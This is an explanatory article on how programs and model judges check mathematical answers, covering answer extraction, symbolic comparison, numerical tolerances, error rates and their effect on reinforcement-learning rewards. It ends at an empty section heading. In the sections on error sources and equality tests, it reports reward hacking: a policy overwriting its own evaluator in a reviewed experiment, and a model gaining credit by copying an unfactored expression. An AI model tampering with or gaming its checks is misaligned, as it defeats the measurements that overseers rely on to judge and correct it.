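# Checking mathematical and data-analysis answers by running code, and how far the checks can be trusted

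## What does it mean to check an answer by program?

Checking an answer by program means using software to decide whether a language model has answered a question correctly. Developers do this routinely in mathematics, and also in data analysis, because many questions in both fields have a definite answer, such as a number or a formula. A checker is any program or model that marks an answer right or wrong. Some checkers apply fixed rules, while others are language models that write code, have it run and read the output before deciding. Both kinds make mistakes, which affect published scores and the models that developers train on the checkers' verdicts.

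### From response to verdict

For example, a model might have to answer the question "What is the probability of exactly one head in two tosses of a fair coin?" The reference answer in the answer key is 1/2. The model writes a few lines of reasoning and ends with `\boxed{0.5}`, a command that puts 0.5 in a box in the typesetting language LaTeX.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, describes the usual checker as a program that extracts a piece of text, normalises it and compares it with a reference. Here it looks for the box, takes out "0.5" and puts it in a standard form by removing things like spaces, dollar signs and units. A checker that then compares character by character marks the answer wrong because "0.5" differs from the reference "1/2", while one that first converts both to numbers marks the same answer right.

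In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) count 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer in the rules for MATH, their collection of 12,500 competition problems. Widely copied grading code applies this rule with a single line that replaces the exact string "0.5" with the fraction, so the line doesn't convert 0.25 to 1/4. When Xin converted correct answers between fraction and decimal form, one common string-based checker rejected 25.4% of them.

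### With and without an answer key

The coin example used a rule-based checker with a reference answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, define such a checker as one that uses a large set of hand-written rules to decide whether two answers are equivalent. It takes little compute to run, but its rules cover only the cases their writers thought of, so it can miss that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same duration, or that 0.5π and 90° are the same angle.

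A language model can instead read the question, the reference answer and the response, and judge whether the two answers match. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses a model this way for olympiad-style problems, with a prompt telling it to ignore the reasoning and to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. That judge runs no code, so it has to do any algebra in its own text, where it can make mistakes.

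A tool-executing judge with a reference answer does the algebra by running code. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives a case where this could help. SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, failed to match −4ni with −4in because the symbols were in a different order and one version set the i in upright type. A judge can rewrite both expressions in Python, subtract one from the other and check whether the result is zero. It still relies on the reference answer and can mistype an expression.

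A tool-executing judge has a harder job without a reference answer, because it has to find out whether the answer is true. For the coin, it can list the four possible outcomes and count the two with exactly one head. For an equation, it can substitute the proposed solution, and for a question about a data file, it can load the file and redo the calculation. Each program depends on an interpretation of the question, and if that interpretation is wrong, the code can run without errors and confirm a wrong answer. Even a weak judge can be of some use. In one of the 58 studies surveyed in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), only 25 to 39% of the answers that a tool-executing judge accepted were right. Its verdicts improved training when they only added weight to votes among sampled answers, but did harm when used as a hard filter.

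### What the verdicts are for

The oldest use is scoring benchmarks. A model answers a fixed set of questions, and its score is the share of answers that the checker accepts.

Verdicts can also help to choose among several answers to one question. The simplest method is a majority vote, which needs no answer key but does need a program to decide which answers count as the same. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on the Minerva models, reports that the 62-billion-parameter model scored 27.6% on MATH with one answer per question and 43.4% when it took the most common of 256. More samples soon stopped improving the vote, but the share of questions with at least one right answer among the samples kept rising, so a checker that could pick out a right answer from the minority could do better than the vote. A new question comes without an answer key,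 so the checker would have to judge the answers without one.

Since 2024 the most consequential use has been as a reward in training, where the checker's verdict helps determine what the model becomes.

### False positives, false negatives and the base rate

A false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers accepted. A false negative is a right answer that the checker rejects, and its rate is the share of right answers rejected. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Recall is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, so it equals 1 minus the false negative rate.

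The designer of a checker has to choose what counts as right. Most checkers look only at the final answer, so they accept a lucky guess. If the designer also wants valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps becomes a false positive, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

Suppose a checker has a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 5%, and it checks 1,000 answers, of which 200 are right. It accepts 180 of the 200 right answers and 40 of the 800 wrong ones, so its precision is 82% (180 of 220). On a benchmark, the model that wrote the answers would score 22%, though its true accuracy is 20%. The score is off by only two percentage points because the 20 wrong rejections partly cancel the 40 wrong acceptances, even though the checker misjudged 60 answers.

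Precision depends on how many right answers there were to begin with. If p is the share of answers that are right, then

precision = p × (1 − false negative rate) / [p × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − p) × false positive rate]

With the checker's two error rates held fixed, the same 1,000 answers give these results:

| Right answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
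|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |

So most of the answers this checker accepts on the hardest questions are wrong. For the same reason, a checker with high precision on one test can have much lower precision on a set with fewer right answers. Huang and colleagues found precision above 99% for three popular rule-based checkers, with an average recall of 86%. If half the answers in such a test are right, 99% precision at that recall implies a false positive rate of about 0.9%. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision drops to about two thirds on a set where only 2% of the answers are right.

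Sometimes a checker gives no verdict because it crashes, runs out of time or abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs on which it returns a verdict. Xin argues for reporting coverage separately, since a checker that crashes on every wrong answer would otherwise get credit for a false positive rate of zero. One checker in that audit returned a verdict on only 87.3% of correct answers but accepted all of those. Whoever runs the checker decides how to count missing verdicts. The Minerva evaluation counted a comparison as a mismatch if SymPy's simplification took more than five seconds, so a right answer that was slow to simplify became a false negative.

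### Verdicts as rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, by scoring its responses and making high-scoring responses more likely. In the version first used for chat assistants, the score came from a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, for a simpler arrangement in which an automatic check replaces the reward model. The policy earned 10 points if its response passed the check and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty that grew as the policy drifted from the starting model. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers.

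Developers used rule-based checks partly because they considered them hard to cheat. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described rule-based validation as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported training on rule-based rewards for boxed answers. Its developers did not use learned reward models on reasoning tasks because these had proved vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds responses that score well without being good.

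DeepSeek-R1 used a training method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced, at that point still with a learned reward model. The policy writes a group of G responses to the same question, 64 of them in the DeepSeekMath experiments. Each response i gets a reward rᵢ. GRPO then computes an advantage, which measures how much better the response did than the rest of its group:

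Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here "std" is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When the reward depends only on the outcome, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage, so the reasoning becomes more or less likely along with the final answer.

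Suppose a group of eight responses gets rewards of 1 or 0. If two responses are right and the checker accepts both, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two right responses get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six wrong ones get −0.58. If one of the right responses ends in "0.5" and the checker rejects it, the mean falls to 0.125. The accepted response then gets +2.65, while the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong responses, so training pushes the policy away from a correct solution.

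A false positive does the most damage on hard questions. If all eight responses are wrong and the checker accepts one, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, more than either right response got when the checker made no mistake. If the checker rejects all eight, the rewards are identical, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Gupta and Joshi conclude that, in general, GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives. They also show that random errors shrink the average learning signal by a factor J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, before the signal is divided by the standard deviation. For the checker in the 1,000-answer example, J is 0.85.

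### Where error gets in

Gupta and Joshi identify four points where errors enter this loop, one of which is the reference answer. If the key for the coin question wrongly lists 1/4, a flawless comparison will reject every correct response and reward every response of 1/4. In data work, one study they review found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of questions that ask for a database query.

Another is extraction, along with its settings. *Tulu 3* reports that models often ignored the requested answer format, so its grader looked for the answer in three ways. That change alone raised some scores on MATH by up to 10 points. Extraction can also alter an answer it finds. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a parser that read a boxed a² as a.

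The comparison itself can then go wrong, as when SymPy failed to match −4ni with −4in. A tool-executing judge has much more room for error at this step, because it writes a new program to test each answer, and nobody has tried that program out beforehand.

The last is the policy's access to the checker. A rule-based checker that only reads the text of an answer gives the policy nothing to tamper with. But if the policy can run code or change files where the checker runs, it can alter the checker. In one coding experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the policy could overwrite its own evaluator. By the end, 99.9% of its responses exploited this, and its real success rate was 1.2%.

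### A short history

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues built a grader that compared a model's answer with the reference answer as strings. This was workable because they had put the reference answers into a consistent format, with simplified fractions, variables in alphabetical order and polynomial terms in decreasing degree. The models of the day got between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems right, so there were few correct answers for the grader to miss.

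A year later the Minerva team added an algebraic check. After applying a longer list of clean-up rules, their grader parsed both answers with SymPy and tested whether the difference simplified to zero. This raised the 62-billion-parameter model's single-answer score from 26.5% to 27.6%. The first judges that ran code appeared in 2023. Researchers gave language models a Python interpreter, had them write programs to test their own answers, and used the results to revise an answer or to weight it in a vote.

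Rule-based graders continued to develop alongside them. In early 2025 Hugging Face, which hosted a popular public ranking of open models, released a checker called Math-Verify. Its old grader looked for answers only in one fixed sentence, and it failed to match "k = 1" with "1" or accept 0.333333 as a rounding of 1/3. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that when Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models on the ranking's hard mathematics problems, the average score rose by 4.66 points. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled, largely because the old grader could not process answers written in a box. Developers soon used Math-Verify for training as well as scoring. The Skywork team based its mathematics reward on it after comparing several graders by hand, but warned that it could still misjudge unusual formatting and problems with more than one answer.

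## How does a program decide that two answers are equal?

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* extracts an answer, converts it into a SymPy expression, and compares it with the reference. No algorithm can decide in every case whether two formulas are equal, so better programming can't remove this limit on the comparison.

### From text to expression

Suppose the reference answer is 7/2 and a response ends with "so the height is `\boxed{3.5\text{ cm}}`". Math-Verify searches the response using a list of text patterns, ordered from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches in several places, the program tries the last match first. It keeps the first match it can convert into a SymPy expression, so if it can't convert the final answer, it may use a number from earlier in the response instead.

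By default, the patterns cover LaTeX and plain arithmetic. The program recognises LaTeX only inside a box or between markers such as dollar signs. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) reproduces the pattern for plain expressions, which finds only numbers and arithmetic that begins with a number. The program therefore finds no answer to compare in a response that ends in "Answer: north" or in a LaTeX fraction without dollar signs. Multiple-choice letters need a separate setting, which Hugging Face advises against combining with the others because the program might extract a stray "A" from the text. According to Hugging Face's *Releases* page, if a response boxed 1 and then revised it to a boxed 2, a bug in an early version made the program read the answer as both numbers together.

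When Math-Verify normalises the extracted text, it removes formatting commands and units, so the boxed answer becomes 3.5. It also turns "10%" into 0.1 and "x = 1" into 1, and repairs some faulty LaTeX, such as a fraction command without braces.

A parser then converts the text into a SymPy expression, which records how the parts fit together. For example, 2x + 4y becomes a sum of two products. A parser that stops halfway can produce a valid expression with the wrong meaning. The old grader on Hugging Face's ranking parsed the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0.

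### A cascade of comparisons

Math-Verify starts with the comparisons that take the least computation. It checks whether the two answers are the same string, then whether they are the same expression in SymPy, so a + b matches b + a. For numerical answers, it evaluates both and compares them to a set precision, so 3.5 matches 7/2. It can also test whether the difference between the two answers simplifies to zero.

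A cascade like this accepts an answer if any one comparison succeeds. Adding another comparison can therefore accept right answers that the earlier ones rejected, but it can't reject a wrong answer that they accepted.

The later comparisons can change a score a lot. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* rescored the same 4,000 responses from Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, to 500 MATH problems. The score was 78.2% with a grader that looked for boxed answers and compared strings, and 96.4% with Math-Verify. The paper attributes the whole difference to symbolic comparison, which probably overstates its effect. Math-Verify also extracts answers differently, and one of the paper's examples, a boxed 1/2 in parentheses, could have been matched with better clean-up and no algebra.

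Simplification can take a very long time, so checkers set a time limit. Xin stopped each check after five seconds, which matches the documented limit for symbolic comparison. The math grader in the Python library pita also screens expressions for patterns that might make SymPy hang, such as too many unknown variables, before passing them to SymPy. Math-Verify catches its own internal errors by default, so an error during comparison looks just like a wrong answer. Since version 0.8.0, developers can choose to see these errors.

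The order of the two arguments also matters, so a developer who swaps them by mistake changes which answers the checker accepts. Math-Verify accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference answer is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but rejects the inequality when the reference is the interval. Hugging Face designed it this way because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise copy the inequality from the question and be rewarded. A setting allows the comparison in both directions. Similarly, a response of "a + 2z = 2z + a = 101" matches a reference of 101, but a response of 101 does not match a reference that contains the whole chain.

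### Comparing sets, intervals and equations

A program can compare two numbers or formulas by subtracting one from the other, but it can't compare lists of solutions this way. It first has to identify what kind of object each answer is. The text "(1, 2)" could be a point in the plane, where order matters, or the interval of all numbers between 1 and 2.

*MARIO Eval* (Zhang, Li and Fan, 2024) describes a checker that assigns each answer to one of a fixed list of types, including real numbers, sets, intervals, vectors, matrices, equations and inequalities, and then applies a comparison written for that type. Only two of the comparisons are basic, one for real numbers and one for expressions. The others break an answer into parts and compare the parts using these two.

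For example, if the reference answer is the set "2, 3, 5", the checker accepts "5, 3, 2" because the order of a set's elements doesn't matter. For a midpoint, it compares the coordinates in order, so (1.0, 4.5) matches (1, 9/2). It accepts [−2, 1) for x ∈ [−2, 1) after converting both to intervals. Math-Verify has similar rules. It checks that two matrices have the same shape before comparing their entries, and it treats a ≤ b and b ≥ a as the same inequality. Its non-strict mode can also match expressions with different variable names.

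The type of an answer isn't always clear from its text, so MARIO Eval can use a language model to identify it from the question. Zhang and colleagues compared the program's verdicts with human judgements of answers to the 5,000 MATH test problems. The rules alone matched the human judgements 97.2% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original MATH grader, and adding GPT-3.5 raised this to 98.6%. But the program calls the language model only when the rules have rejected an answer or crashed, so the model can't catch a wrong answer that the rules have accepted.

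Equations need their own test because x + y = 1 and 2x + 2y = 2 have the same solutions, although subtracting one left-hand side from the other doesn't give zero. STACK, an online system that universities use to mark mathematics homework, can compare equations without solving them. Its *Equivalence answer tests* explains that the program moves everything in each equation to one side and divides one result by the other. If the ratio is constant, the equations match. Here (x + y − 1)/(2x + 2y − 2) simplifies to 1/2, so they do. The test also counts repeated roots, so it treats (x − 1)² = 0 and x − 1 = 0 as different.

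Even a comparison of sets depends on how well the program compares individual numbers. STACK writes the elements of a set in a standard form and compares them as strings. It treats the equal numbers −√2/√3 and −2/√6 as different unless the teacher adds another simplification step.

### Simplifying a difference to zero

A program can compare (x − 1)² with x² − 2x + 1 by subtracting the second from the first, expanding the square and collecting terms, which leaves zero. If the simplification steps are valid, this proves that the expressions are equal.

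Failing to reach zero proves much less. STACK gives an example from the sixteenth-century mathematician Cardano:

∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10) = 2

STACK's algebraic test can't establish that ∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10) = 2. The equation holds because √108 = 6√3, (√3 + 1)³ = 6√3 + 10 and (√3 − 1)³ = 6√3 − 10, so the left-hand side is (√3 + 1) − (√3 − 1) = 2. A checker that treats two expressions as unequal whenever it fails to simplify their difference to zero would reject this correct answer. STACK's documentation recommends adding a numerical test in such cases.

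A stronger simplifier would solve this example, but no simplifier can solve them all. Daniel Richardson proved a theorem to this effect in 1968. Weisstein, in *Richardson's Theorem*, states it for expressions built from:

- the rational numbers, π and ln 2
- a variable x
- addition, multiplication and composition (putting one function inside another)
- the sine, exponential and absolute value functions

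No algorithm can correctly decide, for every expression E in this class, whether E equals 0 at every x.

Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, sketches a proof that starts from another impossible task. No algorithm can decide, for every polynomial p with integer coefficients, whether p equals zero for some choice of integers. The sine function brings this problem into the real numbers, because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is an integer. Given p in the variables x₁, …, xₙ, consider the function

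f = −2 + 4p² + G × (sin²(πx₁) + … + sin²(πxₙ))

where G is a polynomial with large positive values. If p has an integer solution, both p and the sines are zero there, so f is −2. At any other choice of integers, p² is at least 1 and f is at least 2. Between the integers, G makes the sine terms large enough to keep f above 1, except very close to an integer solution of p. So f has negative values if p has an integer solution and otherwise stays above 1 everywhere, and no algorithm can always tell which. A further step turns this into a function of one variable.

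The functions f and |f| are the same only if f is never negative, so no algorithm can always decide whether |f| − f is zero. Poonen applies this to automatic homework graders, which sometimes have to decide whether two expressions define the same function. This step requires the absolute value, and *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975* (2025) records that some people at the time objected to Richardson's including it.

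The only difficulty is confirming equality. If an expression in Richardson's class isn't zero everywhere, a program can eventually prove it by trying more and more values of x with increasing precision, because the expression is continuous and so must be nonzero at some value the program will reach. If a simplifier could also reduce every expression that equals zero to 0, a program could run it alongside this search and always get an answer, which Richardson's theorem rules out. So every correct simplifier fails to confirm some true equalities.

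Richardson's theorem covers the class as a whole, but equality is easy to decide in many smaller classes. A program can always decide whether two polynomials with rational coefficients are equal by expanding them. Even Cardano's example belongs to a class that an algorithm can decide, since it involves only roots and rational numbers. STACK fails on it because its simplifier is incomplete. Such gaps and time limits probably cause more of a checker's everyday failures on school mathematics than the theorem does. STACK normally tries to factor an expression when testing whether it is zero, but this can take too long if the exponents are large. A teacher can switch factoring off to avoid a timeout, but this makes the test weaker.

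According to *What is a closed-form number?*, Richardson later described a procedure for expressions that have no variable and are built from exponentials, logarithms and roots. Whenever it finishes, it correctly determines whether the expression equals zero. *Calcium* (2020), a paper on software for exact calculation, notes that apparently nobody has implemented the procedure in full.

### Testing at random points

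A checker can also substitute numbers for the variables. If (x − 1)² and the student's x² − 2x − 1 were equal, they would agree at x = 5, but the first gives 16 and the second gives 14. One disagreement in exact arithmetic proves that two expressions are unequal, so substitution complements simplification, which can prove that they are equal.

Agreement at one point could be a coincidence. For polynomials, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits how likely that is. Take a nonzero polynomial of degree d and choose the value of each variable independently and uniformly at random from a finite set of numbers S. The probability that the polynomial equals zero at the chosen point is at most

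d / |S|

where |S| is the number of elements in S. With one variable, the reason is simple: a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so at most d of the numbers in S can be unlucky choices.

To test whether two polynomials are equal, a checker can evaluate their difference at a random point and see whether the result is zero. If the difference has degree 10 and each variable's value is chosen at random from the integers 1 to one million, the result is zero with probability at most 10/1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. Testing a second independent point lowers the bound to 1 in 10 billion. The test is also fast for polynomials that are slow to expand, because a program can evaluate an expression like (x − a)¹⁰⁰ without writing out its 101 terms.

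The bound doesn't carry over to functions in general, because it depends on a limited number of roots. The function sin(πx) isn't zero everywhere, but it is zero at every integer, so testing it on the integers from 1 to one million gives zero every time. A polynomial of degree 10 could give zero at most ten times. Testing points that aren't integers would fix this example, but the same choice isn't guaranteed to work for the next function.

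The same problem arises with a much more ordinary expression, √(x²). It equals x whenever x is positive, and a programmer might well test only positive numbers so that square roots and logarithms stay real. The two expressions would then match at all of a million test points. At x = −3, however, √(x²) is 3. The expressions are interchangeable if x is a length, but they are different functions if x can be any real number. The checker therefore has to use the allowed values of x, which are in the question.

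The lemma also assumes exact arithmetic. Computers usually evaluate functions like sine with floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits and round off the rest, so two equal expressions can give slightly different results. STACK's documentation warns against using its algebraic test on floating-point numbers for this reason. In its example, the test failed to match 452 and 4.52 × 10² in a 2022 version of the underlying algebra system. A numerical test has to allow a small difference, so it can't prove that two expressions are unequal when their computed values differ only slightly.

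### How close is close enough?

A tolerance is the largest difference that a checker ignores. An absolute tolerance is a fixed amount, so a and b match if |a − b| ≤ ε. A relative tolerance grows with the size of the numbers, so a and b match if |a − b| ≤ ε × max(|a|, |b|). But if the reference answer is 0 and rounding turns a correct answer into 10⁻¹⁶, no relative tolerance below 1 will accept it. Python's standard function for comparing decimals therefore lets a programmer set both tolerances and accepts a pair that satisfies either.

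Checkers differ widely in their settings. The mathematics checker from CAMEL-AI, an open-source project for building AI agents, rounds to six decimal places by default. The Python library symeval has a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁹ and an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁸. A copy of a reused grading script posted by the Hugging Face user hjkim00 has a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴. These settings allow roughly the following differences from the reference answer:

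| Reference answer | Six decimal places | Relative 10⁻⁴ | Relative 10⁻⁹ or absolute 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 0.0000005 | 0.000000002 | 0.00000001 |
| 1 | 0.0000005 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000005 | 100 | 0.001 |

If the reference is 1/3, six-decimal rounding and the looser relative tolerance both accept 0.333333, but symeval's numerical tolerances are too strict to accept it. The looser tolerance is risky for whole numbers because it accepts 1,000,050 when the reference is 1,000,000. According to a comment in the hjkim00 script, the relative tolerance significantly affects scores for GSM-Hard, a set of school problems with large numbers. Hugging Face tells users of Math-Verify to set the precision themselves if their reference answers contain decimals.

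Some unequal numbers are so close that any practical tolerance accepts them. The best-known example is e to the power π√163:

e^(π√163) = 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

The number e^(π√163) is not an integer, but it differs from the integer 262,537,412,640,768,744 by only about 7.5 × 10⁻¹³. An answer that gives the integer as its exact value is wrong, but all three settings in the table would accept it. Ordinary floating-point numbers of this size are 32 apart, so they can't represent the difference. A program has to calculate at least 30 significant digits to detect it.

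With enough digits and a guaranteed limit on the rounding error, a program can prove that two unequal numbers differ, but the number of digits needed isn't known in advance. *Calcium* gives the example of exp(−e^(−e^N)), which is never exactly 1. For N = 5 it differs from 1 at the 65th decimal place, and for N = 10 at about the 9,566th. If two numbers are equal, calculating more digits will never prove it.

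### Equal answers that don't answer the question

Mathematical equality can also be the wrong test. One of the MATH problems in MARIO Eval is "Factor 36 − 4x² completely", with the reference answer 4(3 − x)(3 + x). A good checker should accept −4(x − 3)(x + 3), which is also fully factored, and MARIO Eval does. But the unfactored 36 − 4x² equals the reference answer too, so if a checker tests only whether an answer's difference from the reference answer simplifies to zero, a model can get full marks by copying the expression from the question. Math-Verify's argument order prevents this kind of copying for inequalities, but an equality test does not prevent it for factoring.

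STACK has separate tests for the form of an answer. Its *Algebraic Form* page describes a factoring test that checks that the answer equals the teacher's and is a product of factors that don't factor further. The test doesn't compare the answer with the computer's own factorisation, since the order of the factors shouldn't matter. The teacher has to decide which numbers the factors may contain. For example, x² − 2 doesn't factor further with rational coefficients, but with real coefficients it factors into (x − √2)(x + √2).

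Some of STACK's other tests check only the form of an answer. One checks whether the numbers are in lowest terms without comparing the answer to the teacher's, so it has to run alongside an equality test. STACK's *Rules-based answer tests* include a stricter kind of equality that allows reordering but no simplification, so a + b matches b + a but x + x doesn't match 2x. This suits a question that asks students to collect like terms, but would be far too strict for most others.

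A benchmark usually stores only a question and a reference answer, so its checker applies one policy to every question. pita's grader is strict about integers and rejects 8/2 if the reference is 4. But Xin treats unreduced fractions as correct, and counts rejecting one as an error if the checker is meant to handle them. The same rejection can therefore be a false negative in one study and a correct verdict in another, depending on what each study's designers think the question requires.

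Whether a decimal can replace an exact value also depends on the question. One MATH problem asks for a point in cylindrical coordinates, and the reference answer is (√2, 7π/4, −6). The human annotators in the MARIO Eval study accepted a response that gave the first two coordinates as long decimals, while the original MATH grader rejected it. If the question had said "give an exact answer", the rejection would have been right. A numerical tolerance that lets a grader accept correct decimal answers to other questions would then produce a false positive.

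Units raise a similar problem. Math-Verify reduces "10 cm" to 10, so it can match a response with a reference answer that leaves out the unit. But removing the unit from "10 m" also leaves 10, so the comparison could miss a wrong unit. STACK lets a teacher choose among several tests for units, and its *Answer test results* page also lists tests for significant figures and decimal places.

Developers sometimes require more than a correct answer. When Math-Verify is used for training, Hugging Face recommends turning off its repair of faulty LaTeX so that the model learns to write valid LaTeX. A response with the right number can then earn no reward because of a missing brace.

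## How often do rule-based checkers get it wrong?

Rule-based checkers rarely accept an answer that differs from the reference answer, but they reject from about 5% to more than half of correct answers, depending on the program, its settings and the questions. Researchers have measured this by rewriting answers they know to be correct and by labelling real responses from language models. Both methods treat the reference answers as correct, so they miss any errors in them.

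### Rewriting answers that are known to be right

Xin tested checkers by rewriting reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as turning 1/2 into 0.5 or adding a line break at the end. If a checker rejects the new version, that is a false negative, and nobody has to judge the case by hand. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It can also reveal false positives, because adding 1 to a number always changes its value and a checker should reject the new number.

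Xin started from 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,990 came from collections of mathematics problems such as MATH. Xin made up the other 2,000 because sets and intervals account for only 0.1% of the answers in those collections, too few to test. Using 43 kinds of rewrite, Xin collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers:

- Math-Verify in its default setting, which reads LaTeX
- Math-Verify set to read only plain expressions
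- a string checker from the DeepSeekMath code, which cleans up two answers and compares them as text
- a cascade that compares strings, then numbers with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, then SymPy expressions

Xin counted a rejection as an error only if the checker is claimed to handle that kind of rewrite. The table shows the share of right answers accepted on that basis and two other shares calculated from Xin's counts.

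| Checker | Rewrites it claims to handle | All 31,266 rewrites | Rewrites it claims to handle, without spaces and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| String checker | 95.2% | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 79.0% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% | 97.2% |
| Math-Verify, plain | 53.8% | 41.7% | 62.1% |

The inputs behind the range from 53.8% to 95.2% weren't quite identical, although Xin describes them that way. The string checker's 95.2% excludes sets and unreduced fractions, which it always rejects. With those included, it does no better than the cascade.

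Changes to spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX setting. It accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction with a full stop or a line break after it. Developers can clean up stray punctuation much more easily than they can write a better LaTeX parser. But changes to spaces and punctuation also make up half the test. Without them, the LaTeX setting has the highest acceptance rate of the four, so the ranking depends heavily on how many full stops and line breaks Xin included.

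The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so researchers who report using Math-Verify without naming the setting leave out a detail that can reverse many verdicts. When Xin removed the made-up answers, the checkers' acceptance rates still ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, so those answers don't explain the differences between checkers. Removing them did move the cascade slightly ahead of the string checker.

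The audit can't show how often these checkers reject right answers from a real model. Models don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often, as Xin acknowledges. The audit may contain far more stray punctuation than real answers do, since a model that boxes its answer usually puts the full stop outside the box. The measured rates therefore aren't necessarily a lower bound, though Xin calls them one because real responses also vary in ways the audit left out. The rates also can't be compared directly with the 38.5% in an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, because that figure is the share of rejected responses that were right.

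### When a checker gives no verdict

All the cascade's losses were cases where it returned no verdict, including every set and every unreduced fraction. Math-Verify returned a verdict on every rewrite, so all its losses were rejections. The cascade therefore needs a parser that can read more kinds of answer, while Math-Verify mostly needs better clean-up.

Repairing the parser could also expose new false positives. The cascade returned no verdict on any of the rewritten sets, so the audit can't show how many wrong sets the cascade would accept if it could read them.

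### Why 10,001 passes for 10,000

The cascade was the only one of the four checkers that accepted whole numbers that were off by one. Its numerical comparison accepts an answer a for a positive reference answer N if

|a − N| ≤ 10⁻⁴ × N

The checker accepts an answer that differs from the reference N by at most N/10,000, so N + 1 passes whenever N is at least 10,000. For a reference of 9,000, the permitted difference is 0.9, so the checker rejects 9,001. For a reference of 10,000, the permitted difference is exactly 1, so it accepts 10,001.

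Xin's results match this calculation. The cascade accepted none of the 1,081 off-by-one answers for references below 10,000 and all 206 for references of 10,000 or more. The overall false positive rate of 16.0% is therefore just the share of test answers whose references were 10,000 or more. The rate would be zero on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

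Off-by-one errors are common in counting problems. There are 10,001 whole numbers from 10,000 to 20,000 if both ends count, but someone who subtracts gets 10,000. The cascade would accept 10,000 as correct. A checker can prevent this by requiring exact equality when the reference answer is a whole number.

### Tests on real responses

Huang and colleagues tested checkers on answers written by models. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected 8,000 responses from four models. GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, labelled each response as matching the reference answer or not. For comparison, two people labelled 1,000 examples, including some from general science, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93).

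The detailed results for three rule-based checkers come from the responses of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Precision was about 99% or higher on all four mathematics datasets. Recall varied much more:

| Questions | VERL | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepScaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
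| General science | 35% | 58% | 47% |

The 86% recall that Huang and colleagues highlight is VERL's average on the four mathematics datasets. VERL mainly compares strings. The other two checkers, which can parse LaTeX, average 92% and 93%. Another test that Gupta and Joshi review had a similar result. On 500 MATH problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones.

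String comparison did worst here, whereas in Xin's audit a string checker did better than Math-Verify. The string checkers were different, but the inputs probably matter too. Real answers often differ from the reference in mathematical form, which string comparison handles badly. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the question asks how many points inside an n-sided polygon lie on two diagonals, if no three diagonals meet at one point. The reference is C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose four corners. The model gave the equivalent formula n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, and the checker rejected it.

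Rule-based checkers reject right answers more often when they come from stronger models. Math-Verify's recall, the share of right answers it accepts, averaged 92% for the two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models and was higher for the two weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the questions each model can solve. Most of a weak model's right answers are to easy questions, where the answer is often a short number. A strong model also solves harder questions, with longer answers that can be written in many equivalent ways.

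Suppose a checker accepts 97% of right answers to easy questions and 80% of right answers to hard ones. If 90% of a weak model's right answers are to easy questions, the checker's recall is 95.3%. If only 60% of a strong model's right answers are to easy questions, recall falls to 90.2%, though the checker is just as good on each kind of question. Recall can also fall this way while a single model improves during training.

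This explanation is plausible, but the models may also differ in how they write their answers. Comparing the models only on questions they all got right would separate the two causes.

### What the choice of checker does to a score

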